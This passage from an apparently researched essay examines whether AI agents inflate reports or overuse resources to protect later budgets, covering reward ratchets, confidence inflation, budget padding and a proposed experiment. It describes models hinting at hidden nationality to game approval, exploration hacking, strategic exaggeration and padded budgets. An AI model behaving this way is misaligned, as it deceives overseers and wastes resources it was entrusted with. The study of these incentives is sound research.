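The protection also failed when the approval came from actual later results. In one experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, and a second step decided whether to grant the loan. Nationality helped predict which answer earned the reward. When the researchers based the approval on decisions by a fixed copy of the model, the model being trained learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries.

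An agent with a lasting memory can carry a plan from one task to the next, and its instructions may give it a reason to do so. An agent told to answer as many questions as possible this month has a reason to protect tomorrow's allowance, unlike one told only to answer the current question. Myopic training, which rewards an agent only for single tasks, removes the reward for long plans but does not guarantee that a model will never make them.

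### Training rules that ratchet

Some methods for training models to give shorter answers contain a ratchet. In *HAPO*, Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025) trained small language models on mathematics problems and kept a record of the shortest correct answer to each. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, plus a length reward that was positive if the answer was shorter than the record and negative if it was longer.

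For a correct answer of length *L* and a record of *h*, the length reward is

cos(π*L*/(2*h*)),

except that it never falls below −0.7. The first correct answer to a problem has no record to beat, so its length reward is zero. In an example from the paper, the first correct answer has 500 tokens and a later one has 167. The ratio is 0.334, and the length reward is 0.87. The record then falls to 167.

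Suppose the model can already solve the problem in 167 tokens. It could do so at once, or it could shorten its answers gradually.

| Encounter after the 500-token answer | Short at once: tokens | Length reward | Gradual: tokens | Length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 | 0.87 | 400 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 167 | 0 | 320 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 167 | 0 | 256 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 167 | 0 | 205 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 167 | 0 | 167 | 0.29 |
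| Total | | 0.87 | | 1.52 |

The gradual path earns about 75 percent more reward, although it uses more tokens and ends at the same length. It earns more because the reward rises fastest for the first small improvement on the record. Cutting an answer by a fifth earns 0.31, but cutting it by two thirds earns less than three times as much. The total reward could not exceed 1.72, no matter how many steps the model took.

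Huang and colleagues went through the problems five times, so a model that solved one on the first pass saw it only four more times. It could still have earned 1.47 with answers of 380, 289, 220 and 167 tokens.

A low record also makes it harder to earn reward later if the model cannot repeat its best answer. Suppose it usually needs 250 tokens but once answers in 167. Its usual answer would earn a length reward of 0.71 against a record of 500, but −0.7 against a record of 167. The model is then in the same position as a factory whose target rises after a lucky year.

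*ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept a similar record but used a simpler reward. A correct answer earns 1 if it is no more than 10 percent longer than the record and 0.5 if it is longer. A wrong answer earns nothing. Under this rule, both paths in the table earn 1 every time, so shortening answers gradually brings no advantage.

The model would still have a reason to keep the record high if its answers varied in length. After a lucky answer of 167 tokens, its usual 250 would earn 0.5 instead of 1. Lengths vary a great deal in practice. After about 55 training steps in one run, answers averaged around 6,300 tokens, while the shortest correct answers found by then averaged around 1,000.

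Both rules ratchet a target for length, so a long answer now can bring more reward later. A model that responded by holding back would use more tokens than it needed.

### Why ordinary updates do not reward delay

HAPO mainly used GRPO, a common training method that compares several answers to the same problem and makes the better ones more likely. Suppose the record is 500 tokens and the model gives two correct answers, of 167 and 400 tokens. Their total rewards are 1.87 and 1.31, so the update favours the shorter one.

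The record is now 167. If the next two correct answers have 167 and 250 tokens, they earn 1.00 and 0.30, and the update again favours the shorter one. If the record had stayed at 400, they would have earned 1.79 and 1.56, and the update would still have favoured the shorter one. The lower record reduces both rewards, so the reduction never counts against the earlier answer that lowered the record.

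The difference between 1.52 and 0.87 therefore does not affect any update. With only two answers per problem, as in HAPO, even the size of the gap between their rewards hardly matters, because GRPO in its usual form divides each answer's advantage by the spread of rewards within the group. This gives any two unequal rewards the same standardised difference.

*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, similarly explains why simple learners defect in the prisoner's dilemma. An update makes an action more likely if it earned a high reward in that round, but does not reinforce the earlier behaviour that led to a favourable start.

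This argument is tentative because it depends on what the training method counts as a high reward. Suppose the method compares each reward with an average over favourable and unfavourable starts. A learner that starts with a loose record will then score above the average, and the update may strengthen the habits that kept the record loose. GRPO avoids this when it compares answers to the same problem, because those answers all start from the same record.

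The results from HAPO are consistent with models that did not hold back, but they do not prove that the models didn't. One model's answers became 49 percent shorter, and its accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points. Average length and the records fell together during training, but deliberate delay would also produce a gradual decline. The length reward did not cause the whole decline, since answers became 26 percent shorter when the researchers rewarded only correctness.

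In another version, Huang and colleagues compared each answer with the average length of earlier correct answers instead of the shortest. They expected lengths to fall more slowly, but answers became even shorter, averaging 3,523 tokens instead of 3,937, and less accurate. The researchers suspected that most answers in the first version had been longer than the shortest correct one, so their rewards were too similar to give a strong signal. The formula supports this, because correct answers more than about one and a half times as long as the shortest all earn the same −0.7. But a learner that took later targets into account would also hold back less under the second version, since one short answer lowers an average less than it lowers a minimum.

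ExpThink provides more indirect evidence. When Bian and colleagues cut the reward for correct but long answers from 0.5 to zero, answers on one set of competition problems shrank from 2,921 tokens to 736, and accuracy fell from about 66 percent to 35 percent. A correct answer that missed the record now earned no more than a wrong one, which would give a learner that plans ahead more reason to keep the record easy to meet. The model instead gave answers too short to be reliable. This fits a learner that responds to its current reward, but the change also immediately made short answers more rewarding, which could have outweighed any tendency to protect the record.

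### Credit across encounters

A developer could give a model a reason to delay shortening its answers by crediting each answer with rewards from later encounters with the same problem. Under HAPO's formula, a model that gives a 200-token answer and then a 167-token one receives rewards of 0.81 and then 0.26. Compared with giving the shorter answer at once, it loses 0.06 on the first encounter and gains 0.26 on the second, so the delay is worthwhile if the second encounter counts for more than about 22 percent as much as the first. The slower path in the table beats giving the shortest answer at once if each encounter counts for at least 71 percent as much as the one before it.

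Researchers already use this kind of credit for other purposes. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) treats several attempts at a task as a single trial and credits early attempts with part of the reward from later ones, which encourages an agent to explore first and use what it learns afterwards. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) also trains over several attempts, in five environments and with a 32,000-token context limit. If a developer trained an agent this way and based its allowance on past use, the agent could learn to use more than it needs in early attempts.

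*MAGE* (2026) combines credit for later attempts with a target that moves. It rewards each attempt for its improvement over the previous one, so an extra point on one attempt reduces the next attempt's reward by a point. If the next attempt's reward counts for 90 percent as much, the agent keeps only 10 percent of the value of the extra point. The formula for a target that moves all the way to the latest result gives the same share.

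The agent still gains a little from doing well early, so it has no reason to give up a point it can earn without losing anything else. Unlike HAPO's length reward, the reward in *MAGE* does not favour small steps. An improvement of five points earns five in total whether it comes all at once or over five attempts, and with any discount, earning it sooner is better. But the agent has a strong reason to give up early points if doing so helps it later. That can encourage useful exploration, but it could also encourage waste if using more early on increased a later allowance.

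### Selection among models

Selection can favour overuse even if no model plans for it. In a thought experiment from *Scheming AIs*, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, and a developer then keeps the agent that did best in the last game. If an agent could sacrifice earlier games for an advantage in the last one, this selection would favour those that did.

In the customer service example, suppose one agent uses only the 80,000 tokens it needs on a quiet day, while another finds a use for all 100,000. Both answer 80 questions. On a later day with 100 questions, the first agent can answer only 80, while the second can answer them all. If the company copies whichever agent answers the most questions, the habit of overuse will spread, even if neither agent knows how the company sets the allowance.

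The result could reverse if the company compared agents by tokens used per question. On quiet days, the thrifty agent uses 1,000 and the other uses 1,250. On the busy day, both use 1,000. The thrifty agent would look better over the month, even though its small allowance left 20 customers without an answer. The company could avoid both problems by giving all the agents the same allowance, based on the number of questions they expect.

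What operators measure also matters for HAPO. Huang and colleagues chose the version of each model that performed best on 500 separate problems, so collecting more length reward during training did not itself make a version more likely to be chosen. If they had instead run many copies and kept the one with the highest total reward, they would have favoured copies that shortened their answers gradually.

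Selection works only if models differ in how much they overuse resources and there are enough rounds for the difference to matter. According to *Scheming AIs*, selection pressure is probably weaker than the direct effect of training updates in many cases, and weaker still when it comes only from researchers trying different methods and keeping what works. The prisoner's dilemma experiment had large populations and frequent comparisons, which were unusually favourable to selection.

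### A model that reasons about its training

A model might also protect its future budget because it has a goal beyond the reward for its current answer. *Scheming AIs* distinguishes the period that developers call an episode from the period over which training penalises a model for ignoring consequences. A model trained on ten-minute tasks could acquire a goal with no time limit, such as solving as many problems as possible, if that goal worked as well as a short-term one during the ten minutes.

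A goal with no deadline may be natural, because wanting to solve a problem does not automatically include wanting to solve it by a certain time. But training penalises such a goal whenever it leads the model to give up current reward. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how often training forces the model to choose between the goal and current reward.

To protect its budget under HAPO, the model would have to work out that the length of its shortest correct answer was being recorded, since its prompt contained only the question and an instruction to reason step by step. It would then have to avoid ever giving its shortest answer. Once that answer appeared beside a longer correct one, the training update would favour the shorter one and the recorded length would fall. *Scheming AIs* calls this "exploration hacking", in which a model withholds a behaviour so that training cannot reinforce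 it.

A model would have to withhold its shortest answer consistently to keep it hidden. HAPO sampled ten answers, two in each of five encounters, so a model that gave its shortest answer only one time in ten would still have a 65 percent chance of revealing it at least once. An agent already in use may receive no training updates that discourage overuse. If its instructions explain how the company sets its allowance and give it a goal for the whole month, it can use more than it needs on quiet days without being corrected.

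## What do AI agents do when their reports or past use affect their allocation?

Researchers have directly measured language models overstating their case when the instructions say that a higher figure will win them something. There is much less evidence on whether models use more than they need in order to keep a later budget. A department that asks for 100 when it needs 80 usually ends up spending the 100, but an AI agent can inflate a number without using any extra tokens, so evidence of inflated reports is not evidence of inflated consumption.

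### Confidence that wins a place

In some AI systems, several agents work on the same question and a coordinator passes on only the most promising contributions. If the coordinator chooses by how confident each agent claims to be, a statement of confidence works like a budget request. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects what agents report in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*.

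The researchers tested six agents, two each from Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 200 web-search questions. Each agent found some documents and stated the probability that they were relevant. The researchers then kept the documents and the first statement unchanged and asked the same model for a final probability under different payoffs. In one version, they only asked again. In another, they told the model that the agents with the two highest reports would earn a benefit. In a third, they added an accuracy score, which is highest on average for an agent that reports what it believes.

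| Payoff described to the agents | Change in stated confidence, compared with asking again | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Benefit for the top two | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Benefit for the top two, plus accuracy score | +0.070 | 51.6% |

Agents were eligible if their first statement had put them below the cutoff for the top two. When only the benefit was at stake, almost all eligible agents raised their reports enough to cross the cutoff. Only two of the six agents could win a place, so much of this inflation cancelled out, as it does when every department pads its budget. Reports also changed when agents were asked again with no payoff, by 0.185 on average, but no eligible agent crossed the cutoff.

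The accuracy score is a weak deterrent because it penalizes small exaggerations very little. An agent that overstates its belief by *d* loses *d*² on average. If it believes 0.6 and needs to report 0.71 to win, it loses about 0.01, while a place is worth 1. With these payoffs, agents always gained by exaggerating enough to cross the cutoff, since the loss cannot exceed 1. So nearly half of the eligible agents gave up a benefit they could have tried for.

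This could be restraint, like people showed in the padding experiments, or a failure to work out the payoffs. A second experiment suggests that this failure explains at least part of it. When the agents had a tool that listed the expected payoff of every possible report, 75.3 percent crossed the cutoff under the same payment rule. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

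Agents with more accurate beliefs would not solve the problem. In a replay where a program chose each agent's most profitable report, DeepSeek had much more accurate beliefs than the other models, but its most profitable reports were the furthest from its beliefs. Zhou and colleagues warn against concluding that DeepSeek is more strategic, because this distance depends on how far below the cutoff an agent starts.

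### Charging agents for the place they take

The proposed remedy is a payment rule that makes exaggeration unprofitable. The rule takes back the benefit of being chosen but keeps the accuracy score. It also credits a chosen agent with the actual value of its contribution and charges it for the value lost by displacing a rival. This credit and charge follow the same principle as the Groves mechanism.

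Suppose two agents compete for one place, which is worth 1 to the agent that gets it. One agent believes its documents have a 0.6 chance of being relevant, and its rival has reported a 0.7 chance for its own. Relevant documents are worth 1 to the platform.

| Payment rule | Expected payoff from reporting 0.60 and losing | Expected payoff from reporting 0.71 and winning |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit and accuracy score | 0.76 | 1.75 |
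| Accuracy score, with the benefit taken back | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Full mechanism | 0.76 | 0.65 |

Taking back the benefit alone makes honesty the best choice, but only by about 0.01. The full mechanism widens the margin to 0.11, because the agent receives 0.6 on average for its documents and pays 0.7 for displacing its rival.

Checking every contribution would be expensive, so the platform audits a random sample and scales up the payments that depend on the result. If it checks 30 percent of contributions, it multiplies those payments by 10/3. This keeps the average payment the same, so the best report for an agent that is indifferent to risk does not change, but the agent's income becomes less predictable. At an audit rate of 10 percent, the variance of payments was about 15 times as high as with full auditing, and the platform checked no contributions on more than half of the questions.

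Zhou and colleagues tested the remedy on models that had the payoff tool. The tool did not mark the best report, and the model made the final choice.

| Payment rule | Average distance between report and belief | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff | Questions where the coordinator made the same choice as with honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit and accuracy score | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
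| Accuracy score, with the benefit taken back | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Full mechanism | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both remedies nearly eliminated the exaggeration, and the simpler one led to the right choice more often. The results show that models will usually pick a high payoff from a list. The researchers did not test either remedy on models without the tool, so it is unclear whether an unaided model would understand the mechanism and report honestly.

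The main argument for the full mechanism is that it tolerates errors better than the simpler rule. When a program chose the reports using slightly inaccurate payoffs, the allocation changed in 11.2 percent of cases under the full mechanism and 18.6 percent under the simpler rule. When the platform's estimate of the benefit of being chosen was off by 5 percent, the coordinator made the right choice on 46.5 percent of questions under the full mechanism and about 15 percent under the simpler rule.

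In the example with one place, suppose the platform takes back only 0.95 of a benefit worth 1. The remaining 0.05 makes exaggeration worthwhile for any agent within about 0.22 of its rival's report under the simpler rule, but only for agents within about 0.05 under the full mechanism.

The proof that agents do best by reporting honestly also assumes that they care only about the current round. If being chosen now brought an agent a larger budget later, the platform would have to estimate what that budget was worth to the agent and take that back too. An estimate 0.05 too low would cause the same trouble. The proof also leaves out collusion, which was the weakness of paying divisions according to each other's forecasts.

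In all of these experiments, the models learned the payoffs from their instructions or from the tool. The results show that models respond to stated incentives, but not whether they would discover incentives through experience.

### A model that states its own budget

Training can teach a model to inflate a report even if nobody describes a payoff to it. In *SelfBudgeter*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small reasoning models to state a token budget before solving a mathematics problem and then keep to it. They wanted to shorten answers and let users know in advance how long an answer would take.

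The researchers first fine-tuned the model on examples in the new format, then used GRPO, the method that compares several answers to the same problem. The reward had these parts:

- An answer in the wrong format earned −1.
- A correct answer earned between 0.5 and 1, and a wrong one between −0.5 and 0, depending on how its length compared with the stated budget.
- The model lost 0.4 if its stated budget was above a ceiling. The ceiling was the length of the original model's answer to the same problem, if that answer was correct. If it was wrong, there was no ceiling.

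A correct answer always scored at least 0.1, more than any wrong answer, so the model could not gain by giving up accuracy to meet its budget.

The incentive to pad arises because the reward depends on an answer's length relative to its budget. The researchers gave the minimum reward to any answer whose length fell outside a set tolerance around the budget. With a tolerance of 50 percent, an answer to a problem budgeted at 800 tokens had to be between 400 and 1,200 tokens long to earn more than the minimum. To discourage needless length, a correct answer earned the most at the shortest length in that range. The table shows the reward for a correct answer of 400 tokens, if the stated budget is below the ceiling.

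| Stated budget | Reward with a tolerance of 50% | Reward with a tolerance of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 444 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 600 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 800 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 900 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the looser tolerance, the model does best by requesting a budget of twice what it needs. The ceiling prevents this only if the original model solved the problem in fewer than 800 tokens. The penalty is zero below the ceiling, so the model has no reason to lower its budget further.

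Wrong answers, by contrast, earn the most at the top of the range, because the researchers wanted the model to think for longer when it was failing. The model has to state its budget before it knows whether it will succeed. If its right and wrong answers are equally long, the two effects cancel when it has a 50% chance of being right. It gains by padding its budget if its chance is higher, as on problems it finds easy, and by understating it if its chance is lower.

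Li and colleagues saw padding when they fixed the tolerance at 50 percent. The model first learned to match its budget to the length of its answers, but later in training it inflated the budget, which moved its answers towards the bottom of the permitted range. With a tight fixed tolerance, the budget quickly collapsed to the length of the answer and the model did not learn to budget well. With the tolerance fixed at 20 percent, the model solved 10 percent of a set of very hard contest problems, compared with 21 percent for the final version.

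In the final version, the tolerance started at 600 percent and fell steadily to 10 percent. By the end, the most rewarding budget was only about 11 percent more than the model needed, which removed most of the incentive to pad. But for roughly the first 85 percent of training, while the tolerance was above 100 percent, a larger budget always earned more reward for a correct answer, up to the ceiling.

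The next table gives accuracy and average answer length for the smaller of the two models. The middle column shows results for a version that the researchers rewarded only for correct answers in the right format.

| Test | Original model | Rewarded for format and correctness | SelfBudgeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 73.1%, 2,865 tokens | 84.6%, 1,258 tokens | 84.1%, 1,232 tokens |
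| MATH500 (harder problems) | 74.9%, 5,327 tokens | 76.3%, 3,123 tokens | 78.5%, 2,327 tokens |
| AIME2025 (very hard contest problems) | 22.2%, 14,444 tokens | 20.0%, 11,095 tokens | 21.1%, 4,288 tokens |

The budget terms made almost no difference to answer length on the school problems, but cut it by more than half on the contest problems, where accuracy changed little. The larger model's answers became about half as long, and its accuracy rose slightly on all three tests.

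The researchers also checked how closely a version with a fixed tolerance of 20 percent kept to its stated budgets. About 98 percent of its answers on GSM8K, and 96 percent on a set of harder problems, were within 50 percent of the budget. On GSM8K, an extra 100 tokens in the budget went with about 79 more tokens in the answer, close to the 80 percent of the budget that the reward favoured. On MATH500, it went with about 103 more. These slopes describe how answer length varied with the budget, so they do not measure the padding itself.

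The padding in SelfBudgeter required no concern for the future, because the model received its reward on the same answer. The reward favoured inflating the budget and leaving the surplus unused, and the model did both, so the padding wasted nothing directly.

### Do agents use more when they have more?

A model trained to keep to a budget may use more than it needs when someone else sets the budget too high. SelfBudgeter lets users set the token budget themselves. When Li and colleagues gave it budgets from 50 to 2,000 tokens for the same sets of problems, its answers grew longer as the budget increased.

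The training reward can explain this. With a budget of 800 tokens and a tolerance of 20 percent, a correct answer earned the minimum reward for correctness if it was 400 tokens long and the maximum if it was 640. Training on this rule encourages a model to use more of its budget, much as a department is encouraged to spend more when its managers judge it by how much of its budget it has used. But this is not a ratchet effect, because the length of one answer does not affect the next budget.

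*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) summarises a 2025 finding by Liu and colleagues that allowing agents more tool calls, such as web searches, did not by itself improve their performance. Agents made better use of a larger allowance when the system kept them aware of it. This finding doesn't show whether agents overconsumed, because performance and consumption are different measures. An agent allowed 100 searches might stop after 10 or make 90 useless ones, and it could perform equally well in both cases, though only the second is overconsumption.

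Agents can also waste a great deal without any budget to protect. Ye and Tan describe a four-agent research system, deployed in late 2025, in which two agents got stuck in a loop, asking each other for clarification for eleven days at a cost of $47,000. The system had no spending limit, so the agents cannot have been trying to protect one. A test of budget protection therefore has to compare an agent's use with what it would have used if its budget were not at stake.

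Ye and Tan also point out that operators typically create an agent for one task and then discard it. Unless something carries over to its successor, such an agent has no future budget to protect.

### Giving something up for later rounds

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested whether agents would accept less now to do better later. Agents running on Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a fixed resource. Each agent's share was its bid divided by the sum of all bids, and each paid what it bid.

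Suppose two agents both value the whole resource at 2. If each considers only its own payoff, both bid 0.5, and each gets half of the resource and a net payoff of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half, but its net payoff rises to 0.9. However, either agent could then do better for one round by bidding more.

The agents' behaviour depended heavily on the instructions in their prompts. When told to consider only the current round, they settled on the selfish bids. When told to maximise their total over many rounds, without further advice, they changed their bids slowly and explored little. They moved to low bids when told that everyone would gain if all bids fell together, and advised to signal cooperation with a low bid, match a low bid from the other side and punish a high one.

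In one round under these last instructions, an agent bid 0.1 against its opponent's 0.2 and earned about 0.57. The best reply to 0.2 would have earned about 0.94. The agent bid 0.1 again in the next round, reasoning that the opponent would probably lower its bid to match. In a related game about production levels, an agent cooperated less in the ninth of ten rounds and acted only in its own interest in the last, when there was no future cooperation to preserve.

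An agent can therefore give up payoff now for payoff later, as protecting a budget requires. But the prompt had supplied the strategy, and Yao and colleagues report few runs. The agents also divided up the whole resource whatever they bid, so lower bids did not reduce total consumption. A large share in one round did not entitle an agent to a large share in the next.

### Agents under renewable contracts

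*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proposes a contract for personal AI assistants that keep their memory, permissions and record from one task to the next. A regular review checks their results and adjusts their budget and authority, which puts them in a position closer to a department's. Su compared versions of this contract in simulations of 3,000 tasks each.

The full contract produced 16.7 units of value for each unit of cost, compared with 7.1 under a fixed arrangement. The share of claimed successes that were false fell from 33 percent to 11.5 percent. A bonus based on the agent's own unverified report had almost no effect.

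Su wrote the simulated agent's responses into the program. Su set the weight the agent gave to its future at zero in the two simplest arrangements, 0.2 in the next and 0.5 in the full contract, and used a formula that made false claims less likely as checking increased. Simulations like these can therefore show which contract works best if agents respond as assumed, but not that real agents respond that way.

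The simulated agent also could not waste tokens, because the system fixed their number by choosing the model, the depth of thinking and the amount of memory for each task. The agent decided only how much effort to make and what to claim. In the proposed contract, the next budget depends on a reputation score that is higher when cost is lower, so an agent that used less would tend to get more later, which is the reverse of a ratchet based on past use.

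Su also ran 240 trials with two real language models on 60 tasks. Describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often they succeeded. Giving them more resources on the hardest tasks raised their success rate from 60 to 100 percent, at 4.8 times the cost. This is consistent with the confidence experiment, because a model can raise a number as soon as the instructions reward it, but a promised bonus does not make a hard problem easier to solve.

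*A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (Wang, 2026) describes a setup closer to a ratchet. A controller uses an agent's average cost on earlier turns and its remaining budget to set a quality target and a cost subsidy for the next turn. The agent's current use could therefore change its later terms. Wang first analyses each turn separately, then has the agent maximise its total payoff over several turns. Such an agent would have a reason to spend more now if that brought it better terms later. In an experiment of 300 turns, the controller cut average token cost by 17 percent compared with a cautious baseline. Wang did not measure whether the agent used more than its tasks needed.

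### A direct test of use-based budgets

None of these studies sets an agent's next budget from its own past use and then measures whether the agent uses more than it needs. An experiment could test this with the customer service agent from the earlier example, if each question required exactly one paid search of a database. The researchers would then know how many searches the agent needed each day and could count the rest as excess.

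The test could run for 11 days, alternating between quiet days of 80 questions and busy days of 100, and starting and ending with a quiet day. The agent starts with 100 searches and scores a point for each question it answers. Unused searches expire every night. Each morning, the agent receives the number of questions expected that day and the next, with instructions to answer as many as possible over the whole period.

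Under the use-based rule, each day's budget equals the number of searches made the day before. An agent that makes only the searches it needs will have a budget of 80 on every busy day and will answer 880 questions in total. An agent that also makes 20 unnecessary searches on each quiet day before a busy one will answer all 980.

The comparison group needs budgets that do not depend on its own use. Researchers can do this by pairing each agent in the group with one under the use-based rule and giving the comparison agent the same sequence of budgets, fixed in advance. This is better than giving every comparison agent 100 searches a day, which would confuse the effect of the rule with the effect of having a larger budget. If both agents in a pair search more than necessary, perhaps to double-check their answers, the difference between them still measures the effect of the rule. Both also lose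 their unused searches, so expiry cannot explain the difference.

Within each group, half of the agents would keep notes from one day to the next and half would start each day without them. Half of each subgroup would also receive an accurate explanation of how their budget is set. This makes eight combinations, four of them under the use-based rule.

| Under the use-based rule | Agent knows the rule | Agent does not know the rule |
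|---|---|---|
| Keeps notes | Can plan to overuse from the first day | Has to discover the rule from its own record |
| Starts afresh each day | Can work out the advantage again each morning | Has no basis for protecting its budget |

The explanation should state the rule without mentioning that overuse could help. Otherwise the experiment would have the same weakness as the bidding game, where the strategy was in the prompt.

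Further checks would help to separate budget protection from habit. If the agent is protecting its budget, its excess searches should disappear on the last day, because no budget follows it. They should also disappear if every day has 80 questions, or if the instructions tell the agent to consider only today. Researchers could ask some agents to request a budget for the next day, which would measure padding and overuse in the same agent. They should repeat the whole 11 days many times with several models and compare complete runs, since the days within a run affect one another.

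All of this tests agents that follow instructions. A second version would train agents under the use-based rule without explaining it. Training would credit each day's searches only with that day's points in one group, and also with points from later days in the other. Both groups would have an incentive to overuse searches, so comparing their excess searches would show whether learning to act on that incentive depends on how training assigns credit.
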